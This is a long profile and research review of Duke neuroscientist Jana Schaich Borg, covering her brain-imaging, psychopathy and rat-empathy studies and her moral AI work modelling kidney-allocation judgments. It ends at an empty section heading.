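# Jana Schaich Borg: from the neuroscience of moral judgment to moral AI at Duke

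## Her training, posts and teaching

Jana Schaich Borg is a neuroscientist and data scientist at Duke University in Durham, North Carolina, where she is an associate research professor in the Social Science Research Institute (SSRI). She studies how people and other animals make choices that affect others. She used brain scans in her early work and later recorded from the brains of rats. Since 2017 she has also published on artificial intelligence, asking how to build a computer model of a person's moral views and whether such a model could help that person make better decisions. She has done most of her AI research with the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer.

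In this work, a moral judgment is a person's verdict, correct or not, that an act or choice is morally right, wrong or better than another. Schaich Borg told the journalist Richard Sergay, in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Us Be More Moral?*, that she doubts morality has a universal definition, so in experiments she asks people what is moral to them. Sinnott-Armstrong told Sergay that a single morality applies to all humans, though not everyone recognizes it. They can still work together because both want the machine to predict the judgments people would make and to leave the decision with people.

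AI alignment means making an AI system act in line with the values or preferences of the people it serves. This first requires finding out what those values are, a step researchers call preference elicitation. They give people choices or questions and infer the values from the answers. In the Duke version, as Sinnott-Armstrong described it to Sergay, a person makes 30 to 50 choices about which of two patients should get a kidney, a computer fits a formula to the answers, and the researchers test the formula on ten new choices.

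Such a formula may predict well and still be opaque, as large neural networks usually are. In an interpretable model, a person can read and correct the reasons for an output. Suppose a model adds points for each child a patient looks after and subtracts points for each year of age. A user can see the points and object that the penalty for age is too steep. In her talk *A vision for the co-evolution of human and artificial moral intelligence*, whose slides the US National Academies host, Schaich Borg commits her group to interpretable methods over "black box" models.

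Schaich Borg traces her path from neuroscience to AI to an interest in violence and in how people might treat each other better. When she entered the field, she told Sergay, everyone took moral judgment to be a very cognitive process, and she assumed that changing it required understanding conscious moral decisions. Around 2005 she began working with clinical psychopaths, who could nearly always tell her the right thing to do, "but they never did it." She turned to emotion and empathy, which she thinks track behavior more closely than stated principles do, and this led her to work with rats. After years of asking how a brain computes a moral judgment, she found it natural to ask how something else might compute one. She also saw a practical use for this, since people's judgment gets worse when they are tired or ill, or have already made too many decisions that day.

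She thinks a neuroscientist can contribute most after the prediction is made. A doctor with a strong moral conviction may not take it well when a computer reports that their decision conflicts with their stated values. Schaich Borg expected such feedback to trigger strong emotional circuits that interfere with deliberate thought, and she called this one of the project's biggest challenges. Her working theory was that the feedback would have to be tailored to each person, but she admitted that nobody yet knew the best way to present it.

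### From early imaging papers to Duke

Her earliest listed paper, from 2005, was about how the brain processes tools, not about morality. The online computer science bibliography dblp, on its page *Jana Schaich Borg*, lists her co-authors as Todd Handy, David Turk, Christine Tipper, Scott Grafton and Michael Gazzaniga, who is known for his research on split-brain patients. The team used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity. According to the abstract on her Scholars@Duke profile, *Jana Schaich Borg*, they found that where people direct their attention affects how upper regions of the cortex process a tool for action, even when people don't intend to use it. A related 2006 paper examined whether practice with graspable objects changes how the brain responds to seeing them.

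Her first paper on moral judgment, another fMRI study, also came out in 2006. Grafton was again a coauthor. It was her first paper with Sinnott-Armstrong, with whom she was still publishing in 2025.

She earned her doctorate in neuroscience at Stanford University, according to her instructor biography on Coursera. Between 2008 and 2010 she published on the hypocretins, or orexins, two signaling molecules that a small group of neurons in the lateral hypothalamus sends to many other brain regions. The hypocretins help keep an animal awake, and most people who lose these neurons develop narcolepsy. Her 2009 paper treated the hypocretins as regulators of arousal, and a 2010 review covered the circuits that link sleep to metabolism. She was also researching morality in these years, and published a brain-imaging study of disgust with Debra Lieberman and Kent Kiehl in 2008. She told Sergay that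 she spent a long stretch of graduate school looking for another species in which to study moral instincts. She had expected to use primates but ended up with rats.

Her first faculty post at Duke began in 2016, according to Scholars@Duke, the university's directory of its researchers, but she was already working with Duke researchers before then. In 2014 she published two papers with the engineer Lawrence Carin and the neuroscientist Kafui Dzirasa at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Both dealt with the local field potential, the summed electrical activity of the many cells around an electrode. Signals recorded from several brain regions at once are too complex to interpret by eye, and the papers presented statistical methods for finding regions whose rhythms vary together. A related 2015 paper described how to determine exactly where the electrodes ended up in an intact rat brain.

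She began working on computer vision with another Duke group, which included the engineer Guillermo Sapiro and the autism researcher Geraldine Dawson. They built an app that measures signs of autism risk in young children, and a later study from this line of work, published in 2019, analyzed how 104 toddlers directed their attention. Although this work is not moral psychology, it gave her practice in finding patterns in large, messy recordings of behavior. In a profile of her, Duke connects machine vision with her search for automated measures of empathy.

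She was an assistant research professor at SSRI from 2016 to 2019 and has been an associate research professor since. Her Scholars@Duke teaching record, which runs to spring 2026, still lists that title. She has also been an associate of the Duke Initiative for Science & Society since 2017 and a member of the Duke Institute for Brain Sciences' faculty network since 2019.

### Teaching data science

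Schaich Borg's teaching has mostly been in data science. With Daniel Egger of Duke's engineering school, she developed and taught a set of online courses on Coursera. In Duke Today's *What Makes Data Analytics so Complex?* (2016), she said that her students were very frustrated by the lack of real company data to practice on, so she built the courses around data sets that businesses had used to answer real questions. Employers complained that their analysts knew the techniques but could not communicate, and so never learned what the people they worked for needed. She later had a similar worry about moral AI, that a good model is useless if nobody can take in its advice.

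Duke was then planning a new master's degree. The proposal, Duke University's *Master's (MS) in Interdisciplinary Data Science (MIDS)*, organized the core courses around a "data-to-decision" cycle, in which students would learn to gather the right data, analyze them, and present them in a form relevant to the decision at hand. It described Schaich Borg as a recent arrival at SSRI. Under the plan, she would be associate director of graduate studies and teach data visualization with Eric Monson. She was also one of two new faculty members who could take over any core course that lost its teacher. The planners expected 20 students in the first year. According to Duke MIDS, the program opened in fall 2018, overseen jointly by SSRI and the Rhodes Information Initiative.

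Scholars@Duke lists her as director of the program only in 2019. A July 2021 podcast notice, Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Machine Morality with Dr. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, Dr. Jana Schaich Borg* (2021), still lists her as assistant research professor and director, but it almost certainly reused old material. The foundation's podcast, Stories of Impact (2020), had already released the same conversation in September 2020, and the titles in the notice match those she gave when she introduced herself to Sergay. She was promoted from assistant to associate research professor in 2019, so the interview probably dates from that year, and Duke's date for the directorship is more reliable. The political scientist Nick Eubank has been director since 2025, according to Scholars@Duke's *Nicholas Eubank*.

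She kept teaching in the program after her directorship. She taught its course Data Logic, Visualization and Storytelling in the fall terms of 2023 and 2024. She also co-wrote an article with the two institute heads whom the proposal had made co-directors of MIDS. The article, by Preiss, Sperling and colleagues (2024) in *Where Data Science and the Disciplines Meet*, is about ways to link doctoral students with master's-level teaching.

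### The turn to AI

Schaich Borg says Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer began talking before she came to Duke, and she joined them once she was there. In 2015 the two men won a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology. According to the Templeton foundation, the team began trying to program human morality into computers that same year. The first paper by all three, *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in 2017.

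They chose kidney exchanges as a test case. In these schemes, patients with willing but incompatible donors trade donors. Sinnott-Armstrong told Sergay that the problem was relatively simple. Schaich Borg pointed out that a small set of people run these exchanges under fairly fixed conditions, which makes it easier to imagine using an AI there than in a self-driving car.

When asked why the work had become possible, she talked more about data than about AI. Psychologists used to bring people into a laboratory one by one. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, later offered a pool of about 6,000 people by her estimate, or perhaps 10,000 with help from other agencies. She wanted a website where anyone in the world could record a moral judgment. She thought public attitudes had changed too, since self-driving cars had sounded "a little nuts" only four years earlier.

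Students did much of the work. Bass Connections, a Duke program that puts students and faculty on joint research teams, ran the first moral AI team in 2017–18 under Schaich Borg, Conitzer and Sinnott-Armstrong. The program's *How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence (2017-2018)* describes two ways to build a moral machine. The team's bottom-up approach was to ask members of the public which facts about patients should count in a kidney exchange, and to revise an existing algorithm to reflect the answers. Its top-down approach started from moral philosophy and game theory. Pairs of online participants played the "trust game", in which one player hands over money, the amount is increased, and the other player decides how much to give back. They then rated how wrong or acceptable each player's behavior was. The team aimed to use the ratings to improve theories that predict how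 people play. Rachel Freedman, an undergraduate on the team, became first author of the paper on the revised kidney algorithm.

The next year's Bass Connections team, *Moral Artificial Intelligence (2018-2019)*, named three problems. The "pluralism problem" is that people respond differently to the same moral situation, and an AI has to take those differences into account. The "new situation problem" is that the AI must give useful guidance in cases its builders never foresaw. The team postponed the "adoptability problem", which is how to make a moral AI that everyone in society would be willing to adopt. It had some early evidence that people accept a computer's decisions more readily after seeing computers decide similar matters, and it planned to test this by varying that exposure. Schaich Borg led further teams in 2019–20 and 2020–21, and her teaching record still included Bass Connections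 research courses in spring 2026.

She co-directs two labs, the Moral Artificial Intelligence Lab and the broader Moral Attitudes and Decisions Lab (MADLAB), which she runs with Sinnott-Armstrong. The Kenan Institute for Ethics' *MADLAB* lists psychopathy, free will and scrupulosity (a morbid fear of doing wrong) among that lab's subjects, and surveys and brain recordings among its methods.

The Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for part of the AI research. Its grant record, *How to Use Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Human Moral Intelligence*, lists $205,147 for July 2018 to August 2020, with Schaich Borg as project director. The researchers set out to measure how ignorance, bias and fatigue distort moral judgments, to compare judgments within and between groups, and to combine individual and group judgments into guidance for social choices. They also promised to look for the best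 way to present the results to decision-makers, the question Schaich Borg had focused on.

The larger sum came from OpenAI. In November 2024, TechCrunch's *OpenAI is funding research into ‘AI morality’* reported that a tax filing by OpenAI's nonprofit arm showed an award to Duke researchers, part of a three-year, $1 million grant. Sinnott-Armstrong was the principal investigator and Schaich Borg the co-investigator. eWeek, quoting a Duke press release, said the money was for algorithms that predict human moral judgments when relevant considerations conflict in medicine, law and business. The grant is now over, though its reported end dates differ. TechCrunch had it ending in 2025, while Duke's record, *Making Moral AI* on Scholars@Duke, lists it as running from July 1, 2022 to June 30, 2026. A no-cost extension, which gives a university more time to spend the same money, would explain the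 extra year.

Sinnott-Armstrong told TechCrunch that he "will not be able to talk" about the work, which did little to reassure people uneasy about an AI company funding research on AI morality. Schaich Borg disclosed the OpenAI money in her National Academies slides, along with support from Templeton, Bass Connections and the Duke provost's office. The papers she and her colleagues published during the grant period do not seem to promote moral AI, whichever funder paid for them. A 2024 paper is subtitled *A Problem with Computational Elicitation Methods*, and the title of a 2025 paper is a question about whether AI can model the complexities of human moral decision-making.

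## Experiments on moral judgment and empathy

Schaich Borg's early studies of morality used fMRI, which detects the activity of neurons only indirectly. When neurons in one part of the brain become more active, nearby vessels deliver more oxygen-rich blood than the cells need. Hemoglobin affects a magnetic field differently depending on whether it carries oxygen, and the scanner detects the difference a few seconds after the neurons were active. Software divides the image into small cubes, or voxels, each containing a huge number of neurons.

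The raw signal from a brain scan means little by itself, so researchers compare the signal during one task with that during another. They call a region "active" when its signal differs between the two. What a scan can show therefore depends on which tasks they compare.

### Consequences, action and intention

The best-known brain-scan studies of moral judgment at the time were by the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues, who used dilemmas like two that philosophers had long debated. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people think pushing him is wrong, and fewer object to diverting the trolley. Greene's group found more activity in brain regions associated with emotion for "personal" dilemmas like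 the footbridge. But the two dilemmas differ in several ways, and the group called its distinction between personal and impersonal dilemmas a "first cut".

Schaich Borg, Hynes and colleagues, in *Consequences, Action, and Intention as Factors in Moral Judgments* (2006), attempted a second cut. They took three factors from three philosophical doctrines:

- Consequentialism holds, roughly, that people ought to do whatever has the best results overall.
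- The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing holds that it takes more to justify doing harm than to justify letting it happen.
- The Doctrine of Double Effect holds that it takes more to justify harm that someone intends, as an end or a means, than harm they foresee as a side effect.

The researchers wrote 36 scenarios, 24 about harm to people and 12 about damage to possessions. Within each set, the choice depended on the number harmed, on acting versus not acting, or on both. They also varied whether the harm was a means or a side effect, and whether the wording was plain or dramatic. After each scenario, participants answered two questions, one beginning "Is it wrong to" and the other "Would you". Participants in earlier studies had judged whether an act was "appropriate", which could mean legal, socially acceptable or morally right.

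In one scenario, you are locked in a room, and behind a one-way mirror a machine holds six people, three on each side. The three on the left will die in ten seconds unless you push a button, which will kill the three on the right instead. Three people die either way, so Consequentialism gives no reason to prefer one option. The deaths on the right are not a means to anything, so Double Effect does not count against pushing the button. The remaining difference is between killing and letting die.

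If the button would kill two people instead of three, pushing it saves a life on balance, and Consequentialism conflicts with Doing and Allowing. The study included both types of scenario. When the harm was a side effect and the wording was plain, participants said they would act 13% of the time if the numbers were equal and 46% of the time if acting saved lives. Yet they called the act wrong about equally often, 65% and 67% of the time. Many were willing to do something that they, or others in the scanner, judged to be wrong.

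The team recruited 28 people from around Dartmouth College and analyzed scans from 24 of them, with an average age of about 23. In the table of main brain results, the first three rows compare harm to people with matching damage to possessions, and the last compares intended with unintended harm to people.

| What the scenario turned on | More active | Less active |
|---|---|---|
| Only the number harmed | Little difference | Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex |
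| Acting or not acting, with equal harm | Right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | Orbitofrontal cortex, temporal pole |
| Acting to reduce the harm | Orbitofrontal cortex, temporal pole | Left angular gyrus, superior frontal gyrus |
| Harm as a means | Orbitofrontal cortex, front of the superior temporal sulcus | Right angular gyrus |

The researchers classified the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which helps hold and manipulate information, as a cognitive region. They classified the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes, and the temporal pole as emotional regions. They had predicted that the emotional regions would respond both to harmful action and to intended harm. These regions did respond to intended harm, but they responded less to harmful action, while the cognitive region responded more. The researchers concluded that reason can drive some objections to harmful acts, as Kant thought,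 and emotion can drive others, as Hume thought. The participants' explanations fit this conclusion. Almost all could cite the difference between acting and not acting, but when explaining their judgments about intended harm, they often said, "I don't know, it's just not right!"

The weak point is reverse inference, which means inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region. The researchers labeled regions emotional or cognitive based on earlier studies and used those labels to interpret their scans, without measuring emotion itself. This is safe only if each region has one function, and few do. Greene and Young (2020) concluded that morality has few if any neural mechanisms of its own. In *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation*, people made moral and visual choices about the same images, and signals in the temporoparietal junction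 tracked the two kinds of conflict in opposite directions.

The response times in the 2006 study don't fit the labels well either. Participants took about 1.6 seconds to say whether they would act in the supposedly cognitive case, where the numbers were equal, and about 2.3 seconds in the supposedly emotional and more automatic case, where acting saved lives.

The results may also include false positives, because the analysis tested thousands of voxels at a threshold that about one in twenty would pass by chance if there were no real effect. The team required clusters of at least ten voxels but did not correct for the number of tests across the whole brain, arguing that the regions matched earlier predictions. This defense is weakest for the most surprising result, the prefrontal response to action, because the team had predicted the opposite, though they did call the study exploratory. They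 also found no link between brain activity and participants' answers, and concluded that the scans probably showed how people process a dilemma rather than what they decide.

Later researchers disputed what the contrast meant. According to Cushman, Murray and colleagues (2011), others had read the 2006 result as support for a "rule hypothesis", that people condemn harmful acts more than harmful omissions because they apply an explicit rule. Their own scans suggested the opposite, since control regions were more active in people who condemned harmful omissions as well as harmful acts, as if overriding an automatic preference took effort. Kahane (2012) proposed instead that brain differences in such dilemmas mostly reflect whether a judgment is intuitive, whichever moral theory it fits. Together, these studies make the neat division between Kant and Hume hard to defend.

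Schaich Borg and colleagues argued that the factors people weigh in hard dilemmas probably also matter in simple, everyday judgments, even though few people will ever face a machine behind a one-way mirror. A meta-analysis by Fu, Song and colleagues (2026), *Neural Correlates of Moral Judgment in Dilemma Versus Non‐Dilemma Contexts*, partly supports this. It found that judging dilemmas and judging plain wrongdoing engage some of the same brain regions, including the medial prefrontal cortex, but also some different ones.

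A more practical worry is that each combination of factors had only one scenario about possessions, and these scenarios were the baseline for most of the brain results. Two of them were designed to differ only in how dramatic the wording was, but 8% of participants said they would act in one and 54% in the other. The gap probably reflects the particular stories as much as the wording.

### Disgust and the moral verdict

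In her next imaging study, in 2008, Schaich Borg worked with Debra Lieberman and Kent Kiehl to test whether moral disgust is the same as disgust at a source of infection. People say that both feces and terrible crimes disgust them, but they may be using one word for two reactions. The team scanned 50 people as they considered acts that carried a risk of infection, incestuous acts, and nonsexual immoral acts. Infection and immorality engaged many of the same brain networks, but each also engaged some that the other did not. Participants rated incest and the nonsexual immoral acts as similarly wrong, but the two produced strikingly different patterns of brain activity. The researchers concluded that there are at least three kinds of disgust and that morality is not a single psychological or neurological phenomenon.

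The second conclusion has held up better than the claim that disgust and immorality are closely tied. Oaten, Stevenson and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Violations and the Experience of Disgust and Anger*, scanned 22 people and traced the shared activity to the physically disgusting things that stories about moral violations often include, rather than to the violations themselves. Their sample was less than half the size of the 2008 one, but scanning more people with the same stories would not answer their objection, because it concerns what the stories contained.

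In 2011 Schaich Borg studied which parts of the brain are involved in deciding that something is wrong, a question the first study had left open. She and her colleagues distinguished deliberation, in which a person weighs considerations, from the verdict, in which the person commits to a conclusion. They analyzed the scans twice, once lined up with the deliberation and once with the verdict. Regions known from earlier moral research, including the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction, were mainly involved in deliberation. Activity in the anterior insula and the basal ganglia differed according to whether the verdict was "wrong" or "not wrong".

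This improved on the 2006 work by connecting brain activity to the answer a person gave, but the problem of reverse inference remained. The anterior insula also responds when people watch someone else in pain, so we cannot tell from its activity whether a verdict of "wrong" consists of a feeling, follows from one, or merely comes with one.

### Why psychopaths can pass a moral test

The 2011 team thought their distinction might help explain why some psychopaths seem to make normal moral judgments but still behave badly, a puzzle that had bothered Schaich Borg since she worked with clinical psychopaths. In 2013 she, Sinnott-Armstrong, Kiehl and others proposed another explanation. They asked 100 adult male offenders to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, and scored how well each man's ranking matched the usual order. They measured psychopathy with the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised,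 a standard clinical scale with two main parts, one for manipulative and callous traits and one for impulsive and antisocial traits.

The total psychopathy score had no linear relation to how well the men ranked the crimes. Men with more callous and manipulative traits ranked them better, but men with more impulsive and antisocial traits ranked them worse, and these effects largely cancel in the total score. Men with very high or very low total scores did better than those in the middle.

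So "psychopaths know right from wrong" can be true of the highest scorers while many other antisocial people judge poorly, and studies can disagree simply because their samples have different mixes of traits. But ranking crimes in the usual order shows only that a man knows what others think deserves punishment, not that he cares. And since the two sets of traits tend to occur together, separating their effects takes statistical modeling, and 100 men is not a large sample for that.

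Other researchers have since found a similar split. *Rational, emotional, or both?* (2021) found that four facets of psychopathy were related in contrasting ways to decisions in dilemmas where one person must die to save others. The review *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) breaks such decisions down into sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms, and a general preference for inaction. People high in psychopathy are consistently less sensitive to norms, but results on their sensitivity to consequences vary from sample to sample.

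The kind of harm may matter too. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, found that psychopathy impairs judgments about frightening people but hardly affects judgments about physically hurting them. If so, a test made up of scenarios about killing and assault would miss much of the deficit. Motivation is another possible explanation. Dolan (2025), in *Psychopathic individuals recognize unfairness but are less likely to punish it*, reported on research in which people with more psychopathic traits punished unfair behavior less, mainly out of self-interest rather than because they failed to notice the unfairness. These explanations are compatible, and none of them implies that knowing what is right is enough to make someone do it.

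### What a rat will give up

Knowing what is right may not reliably move people to act, but another's distress might. To study this, Schaich Borg wanted to record from several brain regions at once, which is rarely possible in people for ethical and practical reasons. Schaich Borg, Srivastava and colleagues (2017) therefore used rats in *Rat intersubjective decisions are encoded by frequency‐specific oscillatory contexts*, with a test based on the animals' dislike of bright light.

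One rat, the Observer, could move freely between a dark chamber and a brightly lit one. Through a clear wall with holes in it, the Observer could see, hear, smell and touch a second rat, the Receiver. Each session lasted five minutes. For the first five days there were no shocks, and Observers preferred the dark chamber by an average of 58 seconds. After that, an Observer had to stay out of the dark chamber to spare the Receiver from shocks. Whenever the Observer entered it, the floor under the Receiver delivered three quick shocks every ten seconds until the Observer left.

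As a group, the 33 Observers lost their preference for the dark, while ten control rats whose neighbors received no shocks kept theirs. Some Observers came to prefer the light. To test whether the shocks merely agitated the Observers and made them run about, the researchers reversed the rule for six other rats, so that entering the light triggered the shocks. Those rats spent even more time in the dark, which agitation alone would not explain.

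The researchers then gave shocks to the 18 Observers that had avoided the dark least. Over the next five days of testing, these rats avoided the dark more than before. The researchers took this as a sign that having felt pain makes another's pain more aversive. But they had selected these rats for their low scores and had no similar group that went without shocks, so extra testing or a drift back toward the average could explain part of the change.

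Next they looked for the brain regions involved by measuring c-Fos, a protein that many neurons make after they have been active. In 15 rats, the amount of c-Fos in the anterior cingulate cortex accounted for 76% of the variation in avoidance during the second round of testing. Studies in humans have also linked this region to empathy. A correlation this strong from so few animals needs replication.

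The team then implanted fine wires in ten new rats to record local field potentials, the summed electrical activity of the cells around each electrode. These signals rise and fall in rhythms of different speeds. Power measures how strong a rhythm is in one place. Coherence measures how closely two places share a rhythm, on a scale from 0 to 1. For regions x and y at frequency f, it is

C(f) = |Pxy(f)|² / [Pxx(f) · Pyy(f)]

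where Pxy is the rhythm the two signals share and Pxx and Pyy are the power of each.

Cagemates damaged the connectors of three rats, leaving seven. The wires covered five regions on each side of the brain: the anterior cingulate, the orbitofrontal cortex, the anterior insula and two parts of the amygdala. The researchers suspected that a region's function at any moment depends on which other regions it is working with, which they called its "neural context". This idea also responds to the problem of reverse inference. If the insula has several functions, a researcher can learn more by checking which regions its activity is coordinated with than by checking only whether it is active.

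The results supported the idea. The best description of the rats' behavior needed both the rhythms within brain regions and the coherence between them. While Observers watched the shocks, stronger alpha rhythms (8–12 cycles per second) and low gamma rhythms (40–60) were associated with more avoidance. Theta coherence (4–6) between the orbitofrontal and anterior cingulate cortex, and high gamma coherence (65–85), mostly involving the insula, were associated with less avoidance. Alpha signals traveled from the amygdala to the cortex, and theta signals mostly traveled the other way. Almost all of these patterns disappeared once the Observers were in the light.

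The model predicted how much a rat avoided the dark over a whole day, rather than each move. When the researchers trained it on six rats and tested it on the seventh, its typical error was 76% of the error from always guessing the median. It did reasonably well on four rats and badly on the three with the most extreme behavior. Time spent grooming and investigating the other rat also varied with avoidance, and the model fit less well once the researchers removed those effects. These results, from only seven rats, are modest evidence for a brain network that tracks avoidance.

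Schaich Borg and colleagues think the behavior is probably related to some aspects of human empathy, but they point out that their test cannot reveal a rat's motives. An Observer might leave the dark to calm its own fear, and nobody knows whether rats consciously understand another's pain. The researchers prefer the narrower term "negative intersubjectivity", which means having a bad experience when another individual is having one. They cite evidence that in people this reaction predicts helping and inhibits violence, even without a conscious understanding of what the other person feels.

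### From brain rhythms to faces

The rat experiment produced too many measures and too few data points for ordinary statistical methods. Ten regions with 100 frequencies each gave 1,000 measures of power, and the 45 possible pairs of regions gave another 4,500 measures of coherence. The researchers had 70 data points for these 5,500 predictors, one per day for each of seven rats over ten days. With so few data points, ordinary regression can fit the data perfectly in infinitely many ways and provides no basis for choosing among them.

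Schaich Borg had already met the general problem in her 2014 papers with Lawrence Carin and Kafui Dzirasa. One paper modeled a recording as a series of hidden "brain states", each with its own mix of rhythms, and let the data determine how many states there were. The other used the firing of neurons across the brain to predict the field potential in a given region. For the rat study, she and her co-authors, who included the Duke statistician David Dunson, borrowed the elastic net from machine learning. It chooses a weight β for each predictor so as to minimize the squared prediction error plus a penalty:

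λ · Σ [α·β² + (1 − α)·|β|]

The absolute-value term pushes most weights to exactly zero. The squared term lets closely related predictors, such as neighboring frequencies, stay in the model together. The researchers chose λ and α by repeatedly holding out a tenth of the data and checking which values best predicted the held-out part.

She later studied synchrony between people as well as between brain regions. Two people in conversation may smile, nod or raise their eyebrows together or a moment apart. In *Predicting Trust Using Automated Assessment of Multivariate Interactional Synchrony* (2022), Meynard, Seneviratna, Schaich Borg (the last author) and colleagues used software to track facial action units, a standard set of small facial movements, while pairs of people interacted freely.

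A simple correlation would miss a smile that someone returns half a second later. The team therefore used dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses two recordings until they match as well as possible. If d(i, j) is the difference between moment i in one recording and moment j in the other, the lowest total cost of matching them up to that point is

D(i, j) = d(i, j) + min[D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)]

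Tracing the route with the smallest total difference back through the grid shows which moments correspond. If two people move at exactly the same time, the route is a straight diagonal, and it bends when one of them lags. Researchers often keep only that total, but this team measured synchrony from features of the route.

The pairs then played the trust game, the money-sharing game that the Duke students had used in their moral AI project. The new measure predicted how much trust people would show better than models based on head movements, on each person's face separately, or on earlier measures of synchrony. The researchers suggested uses in psychology, medicine and robotics. The result does not show whether moving together makes people trust each other, or whether people who already feel at ease with someone tend to move in sync with them.

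## Learning people's moral judgments from kidney allocation choices

Schaich Borg has studied what happens in the brain when a person makes a moral judgment. In her AI work, she and her colleagues try to predict a person's moral judgments from that person's earlier choices. Most of their tests concern kidney allocation, the decision about which of several patients receives an available kidney. Far more patients need kidneys than can get one, and those who go without may die waiting.

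The researchers find out which facts about patients people consider morally relevant, then show people pairs of patients and ask who should get the kidney. They fit a weight to each fact based on the answers and use the weights to score new patients. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) carried out all these steps in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, using data they had collected in 2016 and 2017.

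They first asked 100 people online to name four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age came up 80 times as something to consider, though the instructions had used it as an example. Health behavior, such as diet or drug use, came up 53 times, general health 44 times, and dependents 18 times. The team kept the top three and gave each two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This made eight possible patients and 28 pairs, and another 289 people judged every pair. They chose the young, otherwise healthy light drinker in 94% of that patient's pairings, and the old, heavy drinker with cancer in remission in 6%.

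To turn choices into weights, the team used the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each pair as a contest between two players. When each patient's score is a weighted sum of features, the model is

ln [P(A) / P(B)] = Σ β_F · (A_F − B_F)

P(A) is the probability that a person chooses patient A, A_F is A's value on feature F, and β_F is the weight the person gives that feature. The left side is the log odds of choosing A. A computer searches for the weights that make the person's answers most probable.

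In an invented example, patient A would gain 10 more years of life than patient B, but B has 2 more dependents. If a person's weights are 0.1 per year and 0.4 per dependent, one dependent counts as much as four years of life. The log odds of choosing A are 10 × 0.1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + e^−0.2), or about 55%. If B had one more dependent, the probability of choosing B would be about 55% instead.

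### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

Freedman and colleagues used their scores in a simulated kidney exchange. In the simplest trade, each of two donors gives a kidney to the other's patient. Three or more pairs can also trade in a cycle. Surgeons perform all the transplants in a cycle at the same time, so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney. Nobody can give two kidneys, so the chosen cycles cannot overlap. An algorithm has to choose them because the number of possible sets of cycles grows too quickly for people to search by hand.

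The standard algorithm in the study looked for the set of exchanges with the most transplants, but several sets can be equally large. Suppose a patient with type A blood has a type B donor, and two other pairs each have a type B patient and a type A donor. The first pair can trade with either of the others, but not both. The algorithm breaks this tie arbitrarily.

The revised algorithm uses the survey scores only to break ties. It first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the set with the highest total score among those that reach this number. The researchers thought it would be inappropriate to use the scores to justify giving up a transplant to help a favored patient, because nobody in the survey had compared different numbers of patients.

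The team ran 20 simulations of five years each. Both algorithms matched about 62% of pairs overall, but the revised one matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Almost all of this difference was among pairs that are hard to match, such as those whose patient has type O blood and can only accept a type O kidney. When the team replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, the results barely changed. This is reassuring because Bradley-Terry scores reflect how reliably people chose one profile over another, not how much a life is worth. People chose the top profile very reliably, so it scored 1 and the runner-up 0.24, but this does not mean that saving the top patient is four times as important.

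### What a forced choice hides

Everyone in that survey had to choose one patient. In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, including Schaich Borg, gave people 15 questions about which patient should get a kidney. Sixty people had to choose a patient, and 62 others could flip a coin instead, which they did about 30% of the time.

Researchers couldn't reproduce the forced-choice results by ignoring coin flips or by counting each flip as half a vote for each patient. The less popular patients got 17% of the votes when people had to choose, but 11% when the team ignored the flips and 23% when it split them. Both methods would have matched the forced choices if people flipped coins only when two patients seemed equal. The researchers also describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People who had to choose overwhelmingly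 favored the lighter drinker, but most people preferred to flip a coin when they could. An AI trained on the forced answers would learn to penalize the fourth drink, even though most people would rather not.

In a larger experiment, the team compared mathematical models of why people flip coins. In one, a person flips when the patients' scores are too close. In another, a person flips when both patients score highly. The first model fit best for 27% of the 106 people who used the coin, and the second for 21%. Each person's fit was based on only 20 answers, so which model best fits any one person is uncertain, but the variety across people is evidence against treating every coin flip as a tie.

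John Dickerson, a co-author of both kidney papers, later put similar questions to language models. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 pairs from the indecision research to models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, 60 times each. About 17% of human answers went against the majority, versus 6% or less for each model compared. The models rarely flipped a coin when they had the option. Fine-tuning on a small set of human decisions brought their choices closer to people's, but they still did not match people's uncertainty.

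The comparison is a little unfair, since asking one model 60 times is more like asking one person 60 times than asking 60 people. The models' priorities are more informative, since people favored patients with more dependents while Claude 3.5 Haiku favored those with fewer. Newer models have replaced all of these models, but the result is a good reason to check a model's priorities against people's before relying on the model.

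An AI can also influence people's moral judgments. Schaich Borg had worried about how people would take a moral AI's feedback, and *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Chan, Doyle and colleagues, 2020) tested whether false feedback would sway them. The researchers told each participant that an AI had found they cared about either patients' life expectancy or patients' dependents, picking between the two at random. Participants then chose between patients with longer to live and patients with more dependents.

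In a study of 91 people who got the feedback after ten choices, it made no visible difference. In a study of 322 people who got it before choosing, those the "AI" had told they cared more about life expectancy chose the longer-lived patient 56% of the time, against 45% for people who got no feedback. This difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In a third study, of 369 people, the figures were 45% with the AI feedback and 40% without, but the share rose to 60% when the same false assessment came from "expert psychologists". Only this last effect was clear, and the word "expert" may have contributed to it. Feedback about dependents had little effect in any of the studies. All three studies predate today's chatbots, so they provide little evidence of how far people would follow an AI now.

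### Whether people give the same answer twice

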